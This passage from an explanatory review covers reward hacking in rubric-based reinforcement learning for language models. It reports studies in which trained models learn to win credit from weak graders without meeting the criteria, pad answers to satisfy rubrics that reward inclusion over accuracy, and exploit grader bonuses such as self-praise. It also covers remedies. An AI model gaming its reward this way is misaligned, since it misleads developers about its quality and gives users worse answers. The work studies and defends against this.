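The rubric reward only chose among existing answers, which is the most important limit. In the gender experiment, it had two candidates for each request, one for each job. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers and adjusts to the rewards they receive, often over hundreds of rounds. It can learn to write answers that score well for the wrong reasons, a problem known as reward hacking.

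### Reward hacking with rubrics

An earlier method gave some reason to expect that rubric rewards would resist this. Go and colleagues built compositional preference models, in which a language model scores answers on 13 named features, such as factuality and readability, and logistic regression combines the scores. To test them, the researchers treated an existing reward model as the true standard, trained compositional and standard models on its preferences, and used each to pick the best of many answers. As the number of candidates grew, the trained models' scores rose faster than the true scores, but the gap was smaller for the compositional models.

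In another test, each model picked the best of 16 answers to requests from a helpfulness dataset. Claude 2 preferred the compositional model's choice to a random answer 74 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for a standard model built from the same language model. Go and colleagues did not test biased labels, and picking from a list optimizes a reward much less strongly than reinforcement learning does.

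Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied that stronger pressure by training a language model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. A grader decided which criteria an answer met, and three stronger models checked its decisions. The researchers measured the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected.

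With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on scientific ones. The model was increasingly learning to get credit from the grader rather than to meet the criteria. The grader typically erred by giving credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or only touched on the right topic. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not trend upward.

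Better grading did not make up for incomplete rubrics. After training with the stronger grader on medical questions, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers for 78.4 percent when they judged without it. The new answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9 percent depended on avoiding errors or other faults. The checkers were themselves language models, so they may have shared some blind spots.

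In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied biased graders by adding a bonus to an ordinary rubric reward whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478 of training. The table shows how some of the trained models scored on tests of the skills they were supposed to learn.

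| Training | Instruction following | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Rubric reward without a bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

With the bonus for self-praise, the models ended up worse than before training. Models tended to start exploiting a bonus earlier when the irrelevant feature it rewarded was already more common in good answers. None of the bonuses concerned gender or race, but a grader that slightly favored stereotypical answers would create a similar incentive. A model could then learn the stereotype from the grader even if the preference labels were fair.

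Several remedies change the rubric itself. Answers can satisfy a criterion's wording but not its meaning, a problem that *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) attributes mainly to ambiguous and underspecified criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes fixing such criteria before training. It also describes an existing method that drops a random subset of the criteria at every step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice.

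Demir and colleagues propose a remedy for demographic bias. For each pair of requests that differ only in race or gender, they swap the demographic words in the answers to one version so that they can score both sets of answers under the same request. They then adjust the rewards to bring the two average scores closer together. A developer could add this step to a rubric reward, but it may not be enough, because in their experiments with an ordinary reward model it only slowed the growth of bias during training.
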